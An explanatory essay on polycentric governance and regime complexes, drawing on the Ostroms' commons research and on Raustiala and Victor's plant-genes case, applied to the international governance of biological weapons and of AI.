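# Polycentric Governance and Regime Complexes in Biosecurity and AI

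## What polycentric governance and regime complexes are, and how the two cases fit

Biosecurity covers the measures governments, laboratories and companies use to try to prevent accidental or deliberate harm from dangerous organisms and toxins. AI governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Neither field has one strong international body in charge. A government that suspects a neighbour of making biological weapons can turn to a disarmament treaty, the United Nations Security Council or a group of exporting states. If it is worried about a powerful AI model, it can look to a set of intergovernmental principles, a regional law, a human rights treaty, a series of summits and the developer's published promises.

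In political science, polycentric governance means governance by many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. The term comes from the study of American cities. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states accept on one international issue, and a regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. The term "regime complex" comes from the study of international law. Writers on AI now use both "polycentric governance" and "regime complex", sometimes together.

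Scholars disagree about what polycentric governance and regime complexes achieve. Some hold that many centres of authority work well, and others that they work only around a coordinating core. Advocates of centralisation want a single strong institution, while sceptics expect powerful states to decide the outcome whatever the structure. The two terms imply different claims, so it helps to define them before weighing these views.

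### Polycentricity: from city government to the commons

In the mid-twentieth century, many American reformers disliked how large metropolitan areas were governed, with dozens of municipalities, counties and special districts running services side by side. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) reported that critics usually described this arrangement as a "crazy-quilt pattern" or "organized chaos". The usual proposal was to merge the local governments under one dominant government, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called "Gargantua".

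Their own name for the existing pattern was a polycentric political system, meaning one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. They treated whether those centres really act separately or form an interdependent whole as an empirical question for each case. Local governments might compete, sign contracts, run joint projects or take disputes to a central mechanism. To the extent that they did, their behaviour would be coherent and fairly predictable, and the word "system" would fit.

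Vincent Ostrom (1972) returned to the argument in *Polycentricity*, partly to correct readers who had taken the 1961 article for either a market model of government or a defence of the status quo. He restated his claim that nobody has grounds for presuming in advance that many overlapping governments perform worse than one. For example, the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police. But he did not assume that every polycentric system is efficient either. Efficiency depended on whether the units of government matched the scale of the problems they dealt with, developed cooperative arrangements for joint activities, and had some other decision-making arrangement available to settle conflicts among them.

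As far as Ostrom knew, the term went back to Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), which contrasts an order directed by a single command with one in which many elements adjust to each other within a general system of rules. He admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected those rules. Independent units can adjust to one another because outside rules limit what each may do, and somebody has to enforce them. In an American metropolis, constitutional law set those limits, backed by courts and state legislatures. This matters a good deal when the idea is applied internationally, because countries have no comparable framework above them.

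Elinor Ostrom, his colleague and wife, supplied much of the evidence. Her early research studied water producers in California who shared an overdrawn groundwater basin that seawater was seeping into. In the 1970s she and her collaborators turned to policing, beginning in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and tested the reformers' belief that big departments do better. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across the several indicators they used. In 80 metropolitan areas they rarely found two departments duplicating a service for the same residents. Patrol work went well with many producers, but radio communication and crime laboratories went better with few.

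Her later work, for which she shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, extended the approach to irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. These are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep users out and that what one user takes is unavailable to others. She found that users often organise and protect such resources themselves, and that governments do not always do it better. But the users she studied mostly lived in the same area, could talk to each other and could see who was cheating, and these conditions are weaker among treaty partners who suspect one another of hiding a weapons laboratory.

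### The regime complex: what plant genes showed

The idea of a regime complex comes from Raustiala and Victor (2004), *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. They objected to the habit of studying international regimes one at a time, as though negotiators started with no existing rules. They traced the governance of plant genetic resources, an issue on which at least five sets of international rules applied at once, over most of a century.

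For most of history anyone could take a plant sample and use it. Lawyers later called this the common heritage system, and it covered both wild plants and the varieties bred from them. Commercial breeding put pressure on this system, and in 1961 a convention on new plant varieties, known by its French initials UPOV, gave breeders a form of intellectual property in their varieties, while wild material stayed free. Genetic engineering made ownership more valuable in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium.

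Developing countries, which held much of the wild material, thought this was a bad bargain because they gave samples away and paid for the products. They went to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) rather than try to reopen UPOV, where industrialised states had most influence. In 1983 they obtained a non-binding undertaking that declared all plant genetic resources, wild and bred, a common heritage open to everyone. This conflicted with the UPOV convention. Eight industrialised countries entered reservations, and in 1989 the FAO adopted an "agreed interpretation" that obscured the conflict without resolving it.

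Developing countries then began to favour ownership over sharing because they hoped rainforest genes would yield fortunes, a hope encouraged by a 1991 deal between the drug company Merck and a Costa Rican institute. An FAO annex of 1991 recognised each state's sovereign rights over its plant genetic resources, reversing the position of eight years before. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 used almost the same language and added a duty to share benefits fairly with the country of origin. Meanwhile, trade ministers from nearly all the same states were finishing TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It obliged members to protect new plant varieties through patents or a special system of their own, and was backed by enforceable dispute settlement.

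So the same governments had accepted a rule about benefit-sharing in one forum and a rule about private rights in another, and nothing settled which took precedence. Raustiala and Victor attribute this partly to different groups dominating each forum: agriculture ministries in the FAO, environment ministries in the biodiversity convention, plant breeders in UPOV, and trade negotiators in TRIPS. By the 1990s more than a dozen intergovernmental committees were working on the subject.

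They drew four conjectures from this history, though one case cannot prove them. First, existing rules shape new ones. Second, states look for the forum that suits them best. Third, inconsistencies build up at the "joints" between regimes, and diplomats manage them with devices such as savings clauses, which state that one agreement does not affect another. Fourth, when negotiators cannot agree on a precise rule, they write a vague one and let practice fill it in. The TRIPS clause on plant varieties, for example, was deliberately loose, and its review, due in 1998, had barely begun by the end of 2003.

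### Two definitions that sort cases differently

Raustiala and Victor define a regime complex as an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue. In *Regime Complexes: A Buzz, a Boom, or a Boost for Global Governance?* (2013), Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young proposed a stricter definition, which requires three or more international regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership and interactions that the participants recognise as potentially problematic. They dropped the requirement that institutions be nonhierarchical, which they considered ambiguous and unnecessary.

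In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) argue that the characteristic politics of regime complexes comes from the lack of any agreed way to rank conflicting rules, because a state that loses in one forum can try to revise or undermine the decision in another. They concede that claims to supremacy exist. Article 103 of the UN Charter places Charter obligations above other treaties, certain basic principles of international law are supposed to override everything else, and the European Union's court has its own view of which law prevails. These three claims conflict with one another. Alter and Raustiala also argue that institutions can form a regime complex without visibly interacting. Overlapping authority is enough, since it makes later conflicts possible.

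The choice of definition changes what counts as a regime complex. Three voluntary codes that cover the same ground without friction meet the 2004 definition but not the 2013 one. Treaties that clash but have an accepted ranking would meet only the 2013 definition. Alter and Raustiala seem right that hierarchy is the more basic issue, because an accepted ranking would remove much of the reason for shifting forums. The stricter 2013 test is still useful for checking whether the bodies in a new field interfere with each other yet.

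### A description and a claim of success

A "regime complex" is a structure in which several institutions overlap and none outranks the rest. The term is neutral about how well the structure works, though the original article, if anything, leads readers to expect problems where the institutions meet.

Under the definition given above, "polycentric" already includes a claim about behaviour, that the centres take account of one another. In much current writing it also implies that the arrangement works. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on power in the age of AI that extends American federalist ideas to the world, states that a polycentric structure "creates resilience through redundancy while enabling adaptation through diversity". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is more careful. It cites Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries and suggests that a networked arrangement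 "may well be better suited" to AI than a hierarchy or a single point of control. Both papers extend a finding about local resources well beyond its original setting, and separate evidence is needed to show that it still holds there.

A commentary from UC Davis warns against reflexively assuming that polycentric systems are good, and asks for theories about which configurations work in which settings. It notes that the 1961 article offered a specific hypothesis about urban government, which later uses of the word tend to lack. *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance*, a discussion from the research workshop that the Ostroms founded at Indiana University, concedes that sixty years after the 1961 article, rigorous studies of the causes or effects of polycentric governance "remain few and far between". Such studies are difficult partly because good cooperation may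 be a cause of having many thriving centres just as easily as a result of it.

The distinction between the two terms is not perfectly sharp, since some scholars of regime complexes argue that they have advantages. But it is useful to check separately whether there are many independent centres, whether they adjust to one another, and whether anyone is safer as a result, because a system can have some of these features without the others.

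### From one regime to unconnected pieces

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, placed international arrangements on a continuum from fully integrated institutions with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to fragmented collections of institutions with no identifiable core and weak or absent links. In between are nested regimes, which are semi-hierarchical and have a core, and regime complexes, whose parts are connected but have no overall architecture.

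Whether an issue is governed by one institution or many depends mainly on interests. If nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad area, they will demand one institution, and no viable rival will appear. The world trade system before the WTO came close to having a single institution for decades, because its benefits were large and its rules extended them to every member. When interests diverge, or governments are unsure what they want, they form clubs and add narrow agreements as occasions arise.

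Keohane and Victor use climate as their example of the middle ground between a single integrated regime and a fragmented set of institutions. The UN climate convention has nearly universal membership, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Other arrangements grew up around the convention, including a six-country partnership on low-carbon technology, a forum of large emitters, several bilateral deals with China, and a 2009 G20 agreement to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. They cite studies which conclude that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty about the ozone layer, did more to limit warming gases than Kyoto did. Anyone who maps a field by looking only at institutions named after it may therefore miss the most effective one. Keohane and Victor list six criteria that a regime complex has to meet, and do not treat loose coupling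 as a merit in itself.

The continuum also explains a third term, fragmentation, which is the division of an issue among institutions that differ in scope, membership and rules. An issue can become more or less fragmented, and calling it fragmented is not a criticism here.

### Biological weapons: a ban with a web around it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. More than 180 states have joined and agreed never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the equipment to deliver them. The ban is defined by purpose rather than by a list of agents, so it covers organisms that were unknown in 1972. Parties must also destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use, refrain from helping anyone else acquire such weapons, and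 take domestic measures to enforce the ban. In return, they promise the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

The BWC has no verification system, meaning no agreed way, such as compulsory declarations and inspections, to check that parties keep their obligations. Talks on a protocol to add one failed in 2001. Parties exchange yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks as a political commitment, but many have not submitted them. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. A small support unit in Geneva serves the parties, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has its own organisation with professional inspectors.

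Other measures surround the ban, and people in biosecurity call the whole a web of prevention:

- The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of biological weapons in war, though many states reserved a right to retaliate in kind.
- Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges every state to adopt laws and controls that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state actors.
- The Australia Group, an informal club of some forty members formed in 1985, coordinates export controls on pathogens and equipment.
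- The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, brings states together to intercept suspect shipments.
- The International Health Regulations, under the World Health Organization, require states to detect and report outbreaks that could cross borders, whatever their origin.
- DNA synthesis screening is the practice by which companies that make genetic material to order check the sequence and the customer; an industry consortium adopted it voluntarily in 2009.

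Revill (2023) concludes that in theory this web most closely resembles a "strong global prohibition regime", but finds "strong" too confident for current conditions. He points to the spread of capable laboratories, changes in the life sciences and a worsening security climate, any of which could weaken the regime if its members neglect it.

### AI: many centres, most of them young

The AI map is newer and changes faster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among its members the UN, UNESCO, the G7, BRICS, the Council of Europe, technical standards bodies, safety institutes and summits. The main entries are these:

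- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019, on which the G20 then drew.
- The EU AI Act is a binding regulation for systems on the European market; according to The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment has moved its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
- The Council of Europe's framework convention, open for signature since September 2024, is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
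- The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and, alongside it, an annual Global Dialogue, for which the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap.
- The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, produce declarations and voluntary pledges.
- National institutes, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
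- Company safety frameworks set out the capabilities at which a developer says it will add safeguards, and the developer can rewrite them.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes another body, first proposed by China and still taking shape, and compares it with the idea that dissatisfied states build new forums to contest the rules of old ones. The paper also summarises a 2025 mapping that coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them non-hierarchical, concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised by function, so that many do rather similar things.

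*Mapping global AI governance*, written before the current wave of institutions, described an emerging regime that was polycentric and fragmented but gravitated around the OECD, which it credited with considerable authority over knowledge and norms. Later accounts show little consolidation. Johannes Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, tracks the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy from 2015 to 2024 and reports that no central regulatory institution has emerged. In July 2026, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) still called the landscape "fragmented" in the title of their paper, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), had expected this, arguing that AI would need several institutions with different memberships, more often adapted from existing bodies than built from nothing.

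### How well the labels fit

Biology fits the 2004 definition fairly easily. The BWC and Resolution 1540 both require domestic legislation, and the BWC and the Australia Group both deal with transfers. The devices that Raustiala and Victor predicted also appear. A clause in the BWC preserves obligations under the Geneva Protocol, and one in Resolution 1540 preserves the rights and obligations of BWC parties. The BWC's central article does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol covered. In 1996 the parties filled this gap through interpretation, much as happened with plant genes, by declaring that they read the ban as covering use too.

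The stricter definition also fits, because developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group's export controls conflict with the BWC's promise of peaceful exchange. Two entries fit less well. Synthesis screening is an industry practice and not a regime among states, although Alter and Raustiala allow a regime complex to include private authorities. The health regulations cover all disease and concern weapons only marginally. On the continuum, biology lies somewhere between a nested regime and a loose complex, because it has an agreed core norm but no central institution that directs the rest.

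AI again meets the looser definition easily, but the stricter one is harder to meet. Geith (2026), a handbook chapter, describes "nascent and partially overlapping" arrangements that resemble a regime complex. This caution seems justified, because it is not obvious that three distinct international regimes exist, rather than one regional law, one young treaty and many forums. Voluntary principles rarely conflict, because a state can endorse two sets and act on neither. Where binding laws overlap, drafters have already used the usual solution, a clause in the Council of Europe convention that lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves.

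*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts the label for commercial AI, where standards bodies, the EU AI Act and corporate ethics boards overlap. It argues that the label does not fit strategic AI at all, because NATO and Chinese military programmes, or American chip export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency, are opposed security structures rather than several institutions governing a shared problem. Opposed interests alone do not rule out the label, since the dispute over plant genes was full of them. Military AI, however, mostly lacks rules that claim to bind both sides. The argument is weakest where commercial and strategic AI overlap, because the same model can serve a bank and an army, and a rule about the first use then affects the second. Still, an account limited to OECD principles and EU law leaves out much of what the largest powers care about.

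In a polycentric system, the centres adjust to one another, and both fields show some of this. Private gene synthesis companies in the industry consortium screen orders against a database that draws on the list kept by the Australia Group, an export control club. In AI, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use definitions of an AI system that closely follow the OECD's. These examples show adjustment of lists and vocabulary, which is easier than adjustment of conduct.

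Vincent Ostrom's conditions are more demanding, and both fields fall short on the same one, an arrangement for settling conflicts among the governing units. In biology, these conflicts lead back to the Security Council, where a veto can block action, and in AI no body is responsible for settling them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's work on global AI governance. It grants that polycentric governance allows experiment and learning between institutions, but calls this a very "glass-half full" reading when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest.

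The two fields differ in the general system of rules within which independent units adjust, because biology has a near-universal weapons ban at its centre and AI has no equivalent. The Australia Group, Resolution 1540 and the screening companies all serve a goal that almost every government has formally accepted, even though nobody inspects for compliance. A state that builds a biological weapon has broken that shared commitment wherever it is. A developer that trains a dangerous AI model may have broken EU law, its own safety framework or no rule at all, depending on where it operates and what it has promised.

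## The case for many centres of decision

Advocates of many centres of decision compare them with the single authority that could realistically replace them, given the money, staff and knowledge it would have. Elinor Ostrom's research provides the best evidence for this comparison. Writers on biosecurity and AI have since made related arguments with much less evidence.

### Police forces, canals and forests

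*Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, by Ostrom and Whitaker, compares the service that one big-city police department and two neighbourhood-sized ones gave to people in Black neighbourhoods. They chose this setting because policing there was controversial and critics often cited Black residents as among the least satisfied. In an account of her research by GEO, an outlet on the cooperative economy, Ostrom recalls that people in small cities received services as good as or better than those in Chicago, despite a huge difference in spending. Her team also used a 1966 survey of 2,000 residents in 109 American cities. Larger cities spent more, but higher spending was not associated with better ratings from residents.

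The researchers offered several explanations. Officials in small and medium-sized cities can more easily see how well a service works and what it costs, and dissatisfied residents can move to another town. A small community can also buy a service from a larger producer and switch suppliers if it is unhappy, which a neighbourhood inside a big city cannot do.

Later experience with policing was less encouraging. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili report in *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) that subsequent studies suggest community policing was generally ineffective once American cities adopted it widely, and in many ways unsustainable. They blame the strategic interaction between federal, state and local law enforcement. If they are right, how well small units perform depends heavily on what the larger units around them do.

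The irrigation studies in Nepal used a larger sample and better measures. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems, some governed by the farmers who used them and others by a national agency. Lam measured each system's physical condition, the water that reached farmers in different seasons, and the crops they grew. After using regression analysis to adjust for environmental differences, he found that farmer-governed systems did significantly better on all three measures, and that the form of governance explained more than terrain, physical size or the number of farmers. A later dataset of 229 systems gave the same result.

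The farmers achieved this with dams of mud, trees and stones, while many agency systems had modern engineering. The farmers met regularly, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. But nobody had randomly assigned systems to farmers or the agency, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Most farmers also owned less than a hectare and wanted water for the same crops, which made agreement easier.

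Central planners often failed to notice systems that local people already managed. Elinor Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, recounts how engineers for the Asian Development Bank recommended a large loan for a dam in Nepal's Chitwan valley without noticing the 85 farmer-managed irrigation systems there. Most farmers in the valley were already harvesting three irrigated crops a year. Ostrom also reports that when many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, local rules lost their legal standing. Governments lacked the funds and staff to monitor use, so in practice anyone could use the resources the state now owned.

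A central authority can displace a working arrangement without replacing it. This is probably the most useful part of Ostrom's evidence for international governance, because new international bodies also tend to lack money and inspectors. Forest research is consistent with this. Members of a research network she helped found compared 76 officially protected government forests with 87 other forests and found no statistically significant difference in how dense they were. A separate analysis of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were in better condition when the groups using them monitored more.

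### What talk and fines did in the laboratory

In the field, talking, monitoring and punishing usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated promises from punishment in a series of experiments that tested promises alone, fines alone, and the two combined.

In the basic game, eight players received tokens every round and divided them between two markets. One market paid a fixed return on each token. The other worked like a fishing ground, where the total yield rose at first and then fell as players put in more. A player with e tokens who put x of them into the shared market earned

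w(e − x) + (x / X) · F(X)

where w is the fixed return, X is the total that all players put in, and F(X) is the total yield. The yield was quadratic, which means it can be written as aX − bX². The group as a whole does best when X is (a − w)/2b. But n players who each maximise their own earnings will put in 2n/(n + 1) times that amount, because a player keeps the return on an extra token while the resulting fall in the average return hits everybody. With eight players the factor is 16/9. The best total was 36 tokens and the predicted total was 64, at which the group would get only about 40 per cent of the available gain.

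Ostrom gives these average results:

| Treatment | Tokens per player | Share of maximum gain | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10 | 37% | – |
| No communication | 25 | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 25 | 39%, but the costs wiped out the improvement | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | – |
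| Players adopt their own rules and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Players decline to adopt such rules | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Standard game theory predicted that neither talk nor fines would change anything, because nobody outside the group enforced promises and players had to pay to fine each other. But most players kept their word, even in the discussion rounds, where they learned only the group's total and not who had cheated. Fines without discussion did little good because players overused them. Some players who were fined retaliated against those they suspected of fining them.

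The best results came from the four groups that designed their own system, out of only six that had the opportunity. The more cooperative groups may have been the ones that reached agreement, in which case the 93 per cent partly reflects how cooperative they already were.

Discussion also helped less when players had more tokens. A player with 25 tokens could overload the shared market far more than a player with 10, and was more tempted to do so. Discussion recovered nearly all of the possible gain with 10 tokens, but 62 per cent with 25.

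Researchers in Colombia later played a similar game with villagers who depended on natural resources. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers announced a limit on how much players could take, set at the level best for the group, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under this limit took more than those who could talk. Weak outside enforcement may have displaced restraint that people would otherwise have shown.

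### Eight principles and how they fared

Ostrom at first hoped to identify specific rules that successful communities shared. She and her colleagues recorded 27 rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, where and when, but the rules that went with success differed from site to site. She therefore looked for broader regularities among arrangements that had lasted a long time, and arrived at eight design principles:

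1. The resource and the people entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. Rules suit local conditions, and users' costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
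7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make rules.
8. In larger systems, governing units form several nested layers.

Maine's lobster fishers illustrate the fourth and fifth. A fisher who finds someone else's trap in the wrong place ties a rope on it in a noticeable way, so the owner knows that a neighbour has seen the violation. If the owner ignores the warning, the other fishers are likely to destroy the trap.

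*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies assessing these principles from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and statistical studies 3.50. Nine abstract or theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

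They also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The association with success was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except the eighth, on nested layers, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

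That exception matters because the eighth principle is the closest to large-scale polycentric governance. A weaker test result can come from having few cases as well as from a weak relationship, so it does not count against nesting. But the evidence is firmer for what happens inside a community than for how communities fit together. Cox and colleagues also relied on the interpretations in the original studies, and many case reports lacked information on several principles.

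### From local groups to several levels

Ostrom argues more generally from these findings that people who can make and keep promises do not always need an outside authority. Ostrom also argues that designing good rules is much harder than advocates of central management assume, because rules interact with one another and with local conditions. For example, a limit on who may fish reduces the number of people tempted to cheat, but also the number who can watch for cheating.

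She concludes that every policy is an experiment that may fail. When a central agency makes a bad rule, it applies to the entire coast. Several authorities working separately will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all fail at once, provided that their fisheries really are separate. Local users also know the resource from long experience and see quickly when a rule is not working. They know which of their neighbours they can trust, so they spend less on guards.

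Ostrom thought that local groups also needed larger institutions. Groups with no contact with each other have to learn everything from their own mistakes, and some fail completely. The larger institutions would settle conflicts, gather scientific knowledge, monitor how local systems perform, and regulate resources that extend across many communities. The levels would overlap, and no single centre would direct the whole system. She counted the stratosphere and the internet among common-pool resources, so she was already considering global problems.

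This version is easier to defend than a general preference for small units because it allows for large institutions wherever they do something local ones cannot, and it explains what the many centres are for. It also depends on how large and local institutions work together, the part of the argument with the least field evidence.

### Networks against the misuse of biology

McLeish and Feakes apply a similar idea to biological weapons in *Biosecurity and stakeholders*. They treat these weapons as a "post-disarmament issue" that calls for management or governance. Disarmament concentrates on states and treaties, whereas governance also covers terrorist groups, scientific networks and others who affect whether someone can use biology for hostile purposes. McLeish and Feakes aim to explain why networks and non-state actors have come to play a larger part in governing biological technologies.

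Defenders of the web of prevention add a practical reason for spreading the work. Investigators cannot always tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. In March 2021 the World Health Organization published a joint study with China on the origins of the COVID-19 virus. The study team judged an introduction through an intermediate animal host likely to very likely, and a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. Scientists disagreed about the report, and some called for a more transparent and independent investigation. If the cause of an outbreak can remain in dispute, countries need ways to detect and contain disease that work whatever the cause.

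Much of this work also has to happen close to the laboratory. A treaty secretariat cannot supervise every experiment, but universities can train researchers, funders can ask about possible misuse before they fund a project, and journal editors can ask the same question before publication. Customs officers can look for illicit shipments. The World Health Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health have produced guidance for scientists, so a researcher who works only with animals may hear about the risk of misuse from veterinary bodies without ever contacting arms control officials.

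Overlap can also offer a second route when a Security Council veto blocks a complaint under the BWC. A state that suspects biological weapons have been used can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, whether or not it belongs to the BWC, and the Secretary-General can send a fact-finding team. This route covers only alleged use, so it does not help a government that suspects its neighbour of building a stockpile.

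The network view is most convincing for accidents and for individuals or small groups who need supplies, training or a place to work. Getting any of these brings them into contact with someone who might notice what they are doing. A government with its own laboratories and loyal staff depends much less on outsiders, a difference that the broad term "governance" can obscure.

### Complexity and the governance of AI

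Complexity theorists reach similar conclusions about AI by a different argument. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, describes AI and the society around it as a complex adaptive system. In such a system, many different participants adapt to one another and together produce patterns that nobody planned. Change can come suddenly, and small interactions can have large effects.

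They see several difficulties for regulators. AI develops faster than laws change, and by the time the risks are clear, society may depend too heavily on the technology to change course. Models can gain abilities that nobody anticipated. A government may also panic about a new ability and adopt a rule that makes matters worse in the long run. These difficulties make it risky to rely on one forecast or one plan.

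As a remedy, LaForge and colleagues propose keeping many sources of correction. They focus on negative feedback, or responses that dampen a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating. Centralising AI research too much, or relying heavily on a few interested parties, could prevent these responses from developing. They recommend regional computing centres and public research hubs outside the large companies. They also support a proposed global observatory that would assess risks and keep a database of incidents, and suggest it could consist of linked regional offices.

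But their proposals are less decentralised than this suggests. They want AI institutions to have transnational authority unimpeded by questions of national sovereignty, and they call for public AI research on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both would need a good deal of central money or power. Their reasoning supports having many observers and researchers more clearly than having many separate rule-makers.

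*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), a review article that draws on public health and climate change, sets three requirements: early intervention that can be scaled up, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a regulatory response in time. Either a single agency or a network could meet all three in principle, but a loose group of institutions may find it harder to set the thresholds and act when a developer crosses one.

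The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary on the direction of policy in 2025, *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, comes closer to Ostrom's point about local knowledge. It argues that AI governance will increasingly take shape where people use the technology, such as banks, pharmaceutical laboratories, city governments and hospitals. Someone who runs a hospital probably knows more about a diagnostic tool's failures than a delegate at a summit. The argument is explicitly about the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so it is of little help in deciding who should supervise the training of a dangerous model.

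None of these writers has evidence like Lam's comparison of irrigation systems. They reason from general features of complex systems or from the difficulty of the alternatives. Much of the case for many centres in AI and biosecurity therefore depends on whether the findings about shared resources apply to these fields.

### Whether findings about shared resources carry over

Ostrom lists the conditions that make users of a resource more likely to organise themselves. The resource should be worth saving, fairly predictable, small enough for users to know well, and easy to check with cheap and reliable indicators. The users should depend on it, understand it in a similar way, care about its future, trust each other, be free to make rules, and have some experience of organising.

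These conditions matter because they affect a calculation that each user makes. Suppose that a user expects benefits BO under the old rules and BN under new ones. The user also expects to pay C1 in time and effort to negotiate the new rules, C2 to adjust to them in the short term, and C3 to monitor and maintain them. The change is worthwhile for that user only if

BN − BO > C1 + C2 + C3

New rules become feasible when this holds for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt them. Four features of Ostrom's successful cases helped to meet this condition, and each applies differently to a covert weapons programme and to a frontier AI developer.

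**Visible use.** Farmers can see how much water is in a canal, and fishers notice when their catch shrinks. A covert weapons programme is designed to prevent such observation, and a visitor to a laboratory might see only equipment that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon. Players in the experimental games could not see who had cheated, but they learned the group's total after every round. States receive no such total for secret weapons work, and may learn of it only when someone uses the weapon.

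A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell from the building what a model inside it can do. LaForge and colleagues describe advanced systems as opaque and liable to gain abilities unexpectedly, so the developer may not know either. They add that some harms, such as the spread of divisive political content, are too slight to notice in any one case and only become clear across a whole society. This is a difficulty for their own approach, since local observers may miss such harms.

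Diplomats who deal with biological weapons meet regularly and come to know one another. But the people who run a secret programme do not attend these meetings, and their country's diplomats may know nothing about it, so trust between delegates does not show what their governments are doing.

Frontier AI fits this condition better, because a handful of American and Chinese companies produce the most powerful models. The group is close in size to the eight players in the laboratory, and far smaller than the 475 irrigators in the largest of Lam's systems. But repeated contact encourages restraint only if people expect to need each other's cooperation later. A company or government that believes it can gain a decisive lead has less reason to show restraint.

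**Local monitoring.** In Nepal, the monitors answered to the farmers who would lose water if somebody cheated. In a state weapons programme, the people best placed to notice a violation work for the state committing it and may face severe punishment if they speak out.

A developer's own safety staff have a milder form of the same problem, because they answer to the company that wants to release the model. Government institutes that test models can provide an outside check. The fourth design principle suggests asking who those testers answer to and what they can do if a developer refuses access or ignores the results.

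**Users who bear the damage.** Fishers who take too many fish eventually have fewer to catch. Similarly, a government that prepares a contagious disease as a weapon risks infecting its own population. That risk is a weaker restraint for an agent such as anthrax, which does not normally spread between people, and most victims would have no say in the decision.

An AI developer earns income early and keeps it, while many of the harms would fall on other people. In the worst cases the company's staff and owners would suffer too, but they would bear only a small part of the total loss. This is the same imbalance as in the token game, but with far more outsiders.

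Another difference is how much cheating a system can tolerate. Ostrom and her colleagues judged success by averages, such as crop yields or the share of the maximum gain. Even the best laboratory groups broke 4 or 5 per cent of their agreements, and a canal can keep working if a few farmers take too much water. But a single successful weapons programme could cause enormous harm however well everyone else behaved. High average compliance is therefore less reassuring in biosecurity, and perhaps in AI, than it was in Nepal.

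Polycentrists can reasonably reply that Ostrom thought groups lacking many of the favourable conditions could still organise if the benefits were large enough, and avoiding a catastrophe is a very large benefit. Outsiders can also improve the conditions by providing information, offering a place to settle disputes, or backing up local monitors. Users who distrust each other can start with small commitments and build from there. On this view, annual declarations, screening of DNA orders and outside testing of AI models are attempts to create the visibility and trust that farmers already had.

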